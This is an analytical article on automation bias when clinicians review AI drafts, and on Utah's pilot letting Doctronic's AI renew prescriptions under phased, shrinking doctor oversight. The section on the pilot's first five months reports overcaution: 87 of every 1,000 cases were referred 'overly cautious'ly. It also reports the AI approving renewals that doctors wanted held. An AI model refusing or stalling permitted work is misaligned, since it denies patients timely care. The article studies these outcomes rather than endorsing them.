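An AI can mislead a reviewer by approving someone else's mistake, as well as by writing a wrong draft. Lester, Rowell and colleagues tested this with 30 US pharmacists in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025). Each pharmacist compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference picture of the right drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. They did this 100 times with an AI's advice and 100 times without.

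Half the pharmacists saw only the AI's ticks or crosses for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence. The software made 50 slightly different predictions for each photograph and plotted their probabilities on the chart.

The AI was normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose photographs that lowered this to 79% so that pharmacists would encounter enough of its mistakes. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision.

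| Pills in the bottle | AI's advice | No AI | Bare advice | Advice with confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Reject (right) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong | Accept (wrong) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right | Accept (right) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right | Reject (wrong) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Good advice from the AI helped pharmacists catch wrong pills, but bad advice led them to reject many correct ones. The researchers also conclude that showing the AI's confidence protected pharmacists from error when the AI approved the wrong drug. The evidence for this is very thin, because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles and the comparison is between 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30.

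Pharmacists who saw the AI's confidence were also faster than those who saw only its advice. When the AI rightly rejected a bottle, they took an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 6.3. When it wrongly rejected one, the averages were 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. When it approved the pills, rightly or wrongly, the averages ranged from 4.8 to 5.8 seconds with the confidence shown and from 5.1 to 7.7 without it. Advice without the confidence never made pharmacists faster than working alone.

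Which display is better depends on how a pharmacy weighs the two kinds of error. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong pills, the AI is right 98.5% of the time, and pharmacists respond as they did in the experiment:

| Per 10,000 bottles | No AI | Bare advice | Advice with confidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills accepted | 19 | 8 | 4 |
| Right pills rejected | 535 | 106 | 596 |

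Showing the AI's confidence would stop about four more wrong bottles than showing its advice alone, but would also cause 490 needless rejections. That may be worthwhile, since a recheck is a small burden compared with the harm the wrong drug can do to a patient. But pharmacists in the experiment knew that the AI often erred, and almost a quarter of the bottles were wrong. In a pharmacy where AI errors and wrong bottles are both rare, pharmacists may look less closely. The experiment also used different photographs for the tasks without AI, so comparing either display with working alone is less reliable than comparing the two displays.

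### How wrong advice affects doctors

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in prescribing, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017) asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines contained one serious error. For some patients the software gave a correct warning, for some it gave no warnings, and for the rest it missed the real error and warned about a safe drug instead.

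| Software | Real errors the students missed |
|---|---|
| Correct warning | 8.3% |
| No warnings, and students knew it | 49.1% |
| Missed the error and warned about a safe drug | 77.8% |

The students also dropped the safe drug 64% of the time after a false warning. They had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should check a drug reference, which they could open from the same screen.

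The missing alert may not be the only cause of the rise from 49% to 78%. The students also received a false warning with each faulty case, and some may have stopped searching once they found what looked like the error. Students who have just begun to prescribe are also more likely than experienced doctors to defer to software.

Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the patients. This half scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

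That is an average over all six patients. If the errors planted in three of the cases did not lower scores on the other three, scores on the affected cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted the LLM, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger. Every group in the trial had access to the LLM's advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

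Doctors can also reach the same wrong answer on their own, just as the students in Lyell's study missed nearly half of the errors when the software gave no warnings. A hospital that counts every wrong draft a doctor signs as automation bias will overestimate the bias, because some of those doctors would have written the same order without the draft.

Experience seems to help people reject wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found no drop in physicians' accuracy when an LLM gave bad advice with a convincing explanation,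 but laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%.

These experiments tested diagnosis and image reading, so the effects may be larger or smaller in prescribing. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that a qualified person will notice that a draft is wrong just because she has to approve it.

### Orders drafted from a recorded visit

Software that drafts orders is now part of the record systems many doctors use. Epic has released AI Charting, which listens to a visit, drafts the doctor's note and queues orders based on the conversation. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* reported that seven healthcare organisations were using it at its release. According to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, the last step is for the clinician to verify each order, edit it if necessary and sign.

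After a recording ends, Microsoft's Dragon Copilot also turns spoken instructions into free-text descriptions of orders, and a dot beside the "Orders" tab shows the doctor there is something to review, according to the Microsoft user guide. In a version that works inside Epic's software, Epic then tries to match each description to an order in its own list. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* calls the suggestions "memory aids" and advises doctors to speak clearly "with intent to place an order". Sharp's *DAX Copilot for Epic*, a training guide, shows the message that follows a recording: "Generated note text and orders are ready for review."

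These guides explain how the screens work and don't measure how often the drafts are wrong, but the steps they describe suggest where errors could arise. Suppose a doctor tells the patient with arthritis, "Let's take your methotrexate up to 20." The software has to transcribe "20" correctly, recognise that this is an order and not an idea, and record it. The record system then has to find the matching entry, which needs a frequency that the doctor never mentioned. If it selects a daily order instead of a weekly one, the draft will show the right drug and number but a potentially fatal frequency.

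A missing order is harder to notice than an incorrect one. If the doctor also asked for a blood test and the software missed it, the screen shows only the methotrexate order, with nothing to correct. A doctor who used to enter every order herself may now rely on the list to remember what she decided.

The doctor has one advantage over the pharmacist at Amazon because she knows what she meant to prescribe. A dose preview like the one that could have helped Lucca would also help the doctor, because she could compare 80 mg over four weeks with what she intended. The comparison becomes less reliable if she reviews the orders hours later, after a dozen other patients.

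### When better drafts make reviewers less careful

Suppose that 2% of an AI's drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. The number that get through is:

errors passed = drafts × share wrong × share of wrong drafts missed

If 2% of drafts are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those, they will approve 6 wrong drafts in every 1,000 (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 6). A model that produces half as many wrong drafts will also halve the number approved, but only if reviewers stay as careful as before.

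| Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts caught | Errors passed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 6 |
| 1% | 70% | 3 |
| 1% | 40% | 6 |
| 1% | 20% | 8 |
| 0.5% | None | 5 |

If reviewers catch only 40% of the errors in the better drafts, the improvement is lost, and if they catch fewer, patients are worse off. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that people miss a larger share of a machine's errors when it is highly accurate. A reviewer who finds a mistake in one draft in 50 has a reason to keep reading, but may not if it is only one in 1,000.

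The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, examined mistakes made by the same kind of pill-recognition AI that Lester's team used. In 93% of these mistakes, the AI confused two pills of the same colour and shape, which a tired pharmacist could easily confuse too. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of errors as drafts improve, even if they try just as hard.

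Still, reviewers would have to become much less careful to cancel out a large improvement in the drafts. Lyell's students missed 49% of errors when they had no warnings and 78% when the warnings were faulty. If reviewers' miss rate rose from 49% to 78% while wrong drafts fell from 2% to 1%, the errors passed would still drop, from about 10 per 1,000 to 8. In the last row of the table, the drafts are so good that no review at all would let through fewer errors than the original system did with review. That is one argument for issuing prescriptions without a clinician's approval, but it ignores how serious each error is, counting a wrong label for a skin cream the same as methotrexate mistakenly prescribed daily.

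### Keeping the review real

Lyell and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias, including training and prompts to verify, had little success. Changing what reviewers see or do is more promising than asking them to be careful.

MEDIC's refusal rules would suit orders drafted from speech. If the doctor never mentioned a frequency, the software should leave the field empty instead of filling in a likely value. Someone could approve a wrong value with one click, but an empty field stops the order until someone fills it in.

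The screen could show the doctor's words beside the software's order, so that "take your methotrexate up to 20" appears next to "methotrexate 20 mg, daily". The doctor could then see at a glance that the software added "daily", without searching a transcript. This won't help if she said the wrong thing.

For a drug the patient already takes, the software could highlight whatever differs from the current prescription, such as "15 mg → 20 mg" or "weekly → daily". This draws attention to the parts most likely to be wrong, but reviewers may stop reading anything that isn't highlighted. An order that repeats an old mistake would have no highlights, so highlighting suits changed orders better than renewals.

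In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six fictional patients, with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light signalling how much confidence to place in the advice, based on ratings from three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

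The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. A light based on other LLMs could turn green on an error that they all share. Asking a model for its own confidence may be no safer, as Pais and colleagues found that the larger model's confidence scores were misleadingly high on the difficult prescriptions. A developer should check that low confidence predicts errors before putting it on the screen.

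The most demanding design hides the draft until the doctor has entered the dose and frequency. If she types "20 mg weekly" and the draft reads "daily", the software shows both and she must choose one. As with typing a patient's initials, she has to recall what she intended, so she can't approve the draft by habit.

Evidence is mixed on whether clinicians should see an AI's advice before or after making their own decision. Kim and colleagues describe one experiment in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the advice after deciding for themselves, and another in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it first. The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds after seeing the advice. A dose check is less likely to have that problem, because the doctor can't sign until she has resolved any mismatch.

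False challenges also reduce trust in the AI somewhat. In Kim's experiment, 50 pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after each bottle. When the AI wrongly rejected the right pills, trust fell by about two points more if it had interrupted after the pharmacist had decided than if its advice had been visible from the start. The difference is small, but it could add up if false challenges were common.

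Entering the dose first also uses up some of the time that drafting was meant to save. It makes sense for a short list of drugs where a wrong dose can kill, such as methotrexate, insulin and opioids. For other drugs, a hospital could show the source and mark changes, then test whether reviewers are reading the drafts. It could add a few drafts with known errors to the queue and have the software withdraw any approved ones before they reach a pharmacy. If doctors catch 14 of 20 such drafts in one year and 8 of 20 after an upgrade to a better model, the hospital has reason to suspect that the upgrade has made them less careful.

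## Renewing prescriptions without a doctor's confirmation

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions for long-term medicines. Doctors must approve every renewal at first, but the plan drops this requirement in stages. The AI belongs to Doctronic, a New York startup that also runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors.

### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs that Doctronic's AI may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. Despite its title, the document is the version that the parties signed in October 2025.

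The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, methotrexate and warfarin, but it includes two newer blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban.

A renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside verification service.
2. She photographs the bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to hers.
3. The software looks for a more recent prescription in the records of Surescripts, the prescription network. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
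4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah, for example because her answers conflict or suggest that the drug is harming her.

The third step is a useful safeguard because its information doesn't come from the patient. But Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such a record can miss, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new pregnancy and a doctor's note that the drug has been stopped.

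### How Utah set its rules aside

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Its AI office can suspend such rules for a limited time, but only together with the agency that enforces them. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice. It also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, even if the doctor never dealt with the patient.

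The agreement does not change federal law or patients' right to sue. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year.

It is less clear who would pay for a mistake. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. But the AI office found a claim in the company's terms of service that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the claim and lifting the cap for renewals.

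### From 250 patients to spot checks

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases. The table's last column gives the highest rate of serious errors consistent with finding none, at 95% confidence and counting one renewal per patient.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | 1.2% |
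| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has sent it | 0.24%, with phase one included |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number sampled |

The 1.2% comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a clean run of 250 became unlikely. If 1.2% of renewals contained a serious error, the chance of seeing none would be:

(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05

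A perfect first phase would therefore rule out anything much above 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals, but it could easily miss rarer ones.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 250 | Chance of none in 1,250 | Errors in 100,000 later renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost zero | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% | 10 |

Press accounts describe a stricter test than the signed agreement does. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would mean 2,250 prescriptions across the nine classes on the drug list. The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total, which gives very little information about any one class. For example, five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or similar drugs that prevent clots. If patients requested every drug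 equally often, about seven of the 250 would be renewing one of these, and seven renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate of 35%.

These calculations also assume that reviewers recognise every serious error, but they can't if the AI never asked about the problem. Some harms appear only weeks after a renewal, and Doctronic has to report only the ones it learns about.

Spot checks are even weaker. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a month and 10 contain a serious error. A 10% sample has about a 35% chance of including none of those 10, and a 5% sample has about a 60% chance. Any faulty renewal in the sample has already gone to the pharmacy by the time someone reviews it.

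The state doesn't have to end phase one after the 250th patient. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the AI must first show "consistent safety". The agreement names measures for this, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set a score that the AI has to reach.

### A test on urgent care

Before the pilot, Doctronic told Utah that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. State officials said this helped them decide to go ahead, according to Medical Economics (2026).

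In urgent care, a doctor usually has to work out what is causing a new complaint, such as a sore throat, and choose a short treatment. When renewing a prescription, the doctor already knows the drug and has to find out whether anything has changed that makes it unsafe or useless. The AI could be good at urgent care and still miss that a patient's kidneys have deteriorated.

The figure is also less impressive given that the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases in the same study. The treatment plans may have matched more often because many illnesses call for the same treatment, such as rest and fluids. Doctronic's scientists wrote the study, and nobody had independently reviewed it by July 2026, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

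### The first five months

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before renewing the other 9%.

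A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Out of 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
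| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Overly cautious | 87 |

Without the doctors, the AI would have sent out all 720 renewals, including 65 that the first doctor wanted to hold. It is unclear how much harm this would have done. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analyzed the disagreements and rated them as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most.

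The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and might also have questioned some of the 655 that the first approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered, and doctors who see an AI's answer first tend to favour it. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could address some of these problems.

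*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors can agree on a renewal and both be wrong because neither knows about a recent blood test.

The AI may also change between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would prevent some of the 87 needless referrals, but the AI could also approve requests from some of the 193 patients it was right to refer. Any substantial change should restart the count of 250, because a more cautious system handled the earlier patients' requests.

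The Associated Press reported in July that doctors still reviewed every order, although Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a doctor approving each order. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* may give patients a different impression, because it advertises renewals "without a physician in the loop".

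### The case for access

Many patients stop taking a medicine because renewing it is too much trouble. The AI office's memo cites estimates that link missed medicines to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A new patient there may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

The doctor's confirmation, which the AI would replace, is also often superficial. The office points out that in many clinics a covering doctor works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval.

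These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary renewals are as safe as critics imply. But the office concedes that a pharmacist talks to patients face to face and may know their history, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

The 125,000 deaths are not an estimate of how many lives the pilot could save. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, but he counted patients who can't afford their medicine in that share, and a renewal doesn't help them. The state's early update had no robust evidence of benefit because the state planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

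Much of the gain in access comes from letting patients request renewals online at any hour, which they can do even if a doctor still approves each one. Removing the doctor's approval saves the doctor time, and perhaps the patient too. That could matter a great deal if the service grew to millions of renewals, but it is a smaller benefit than supporters usually describe.

### The doctors' objections

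On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, though the Associated Press dates their letter to March. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

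The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American Medical Association (AMA) also objected, warning that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI without a doctor's input "poses serious risks to patients and physicians alike", according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*.

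Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, attributes such resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but that doesn't make Smith's example wrong.

The state refused to suspend the pilot, reasoning that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That reasoning addresses the board's objection only for phase one. Once the AI sends renewals before anyone reviews them, the state will need evidence that the AI is safe without that check.

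The state responded to some of the clinical concerns. In May, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each refill, and to send any "yes" to a doctor. It also wanted current laboratory results on file. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the office's argument, in the same memo, that complete medical records matter less because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

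The office decided not to require access to the patient's full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and note why any decline. Requiring access would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, who may need the service most. A compromise would be to require the record only for riskier drugs.

Utah has approved other pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that one of them, from Nolla Health, lets an AI write initial prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, check those for the next 400 weekly, and then review a sample of at least 10% each month. Even if doctors find no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could still be 3%, but that is easier to accept for a cream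 that may redden the skin than for a blood thinner. Nolla also met the medical board before its launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

### What federal rules ask of a reviewer

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if it advises a health professional and lets her independently review the basis for its advice, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on the exemption asks developers to explain the software's inputs, logic and limits in terms she can understand.

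This condition requires the software to be designed so that the doctor can review the advice, but it does little to ensure that she does. Software may fully meet the condition even when a doctor uses it to approve 50 renewals in five minutes.

Doctronic's AI seems a poor fit for the exemption because it deals directly with patients. In phase one, the company could at least argue that the AI only advises the doctor who approves the renewal. From phase two on, no professional reviews the advice before it takes effect.

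Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. In January, the FDA declined to comment on the pilot and called the issue outside its purview, according to Politico. In July, an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot, and the Associated Press reported that the FDA planned a hands-off approach. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might leave the matter to states or step in later.

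In practice, then, the main rule requiring a doctor to confirm these renewals is Utah's agreement, and it provides for its own relaxation.

### The checks that remain

When a doctor no longer approves renewals, the pharmacist is the first professional to see them. Doctronic has to label each one as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it to one of the company's doctors. The renewal may also carry a doctor's name, so without the label a pharmacist might think the doctor had checked it. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can also do things the AI can't, such as measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril. But a busy pharmacist may not do so unless required to.

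The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point. She knows best how she feels, but she has come to renew her tablets and may not connect a new cough with one of them. She may also play down a side effect if she thinks reporting it will delay the renewal.

The doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell the doctor. The company sends the renewal to Surescripts, so a doctor who checks the patient's medication history could find it.

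Renewing prescriptions without a doctor's confirmation weakens cancellation as a safeguard. If a doctor stops a drug after the AI has renewed it, the clinic's cancellation message may close only the original prescription and leave the renewal active. If the doctor stopped the drug before the renewal but the cancellation never reached the pharmacy, the AI could find what looks like a valid prescription and renew it.

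Doctronic could reduce both risks by sending the original prescriber a notice of each renewal, with a button that cancels it at the pharmacy. In phase two, the company could also hold a renewal for a day if the patient still has tablets left, as most patients renewing a long-term medicine do. Its doctors would then finish their review before the patient collected the drug, and patients about to run out could still get theirs immediately.
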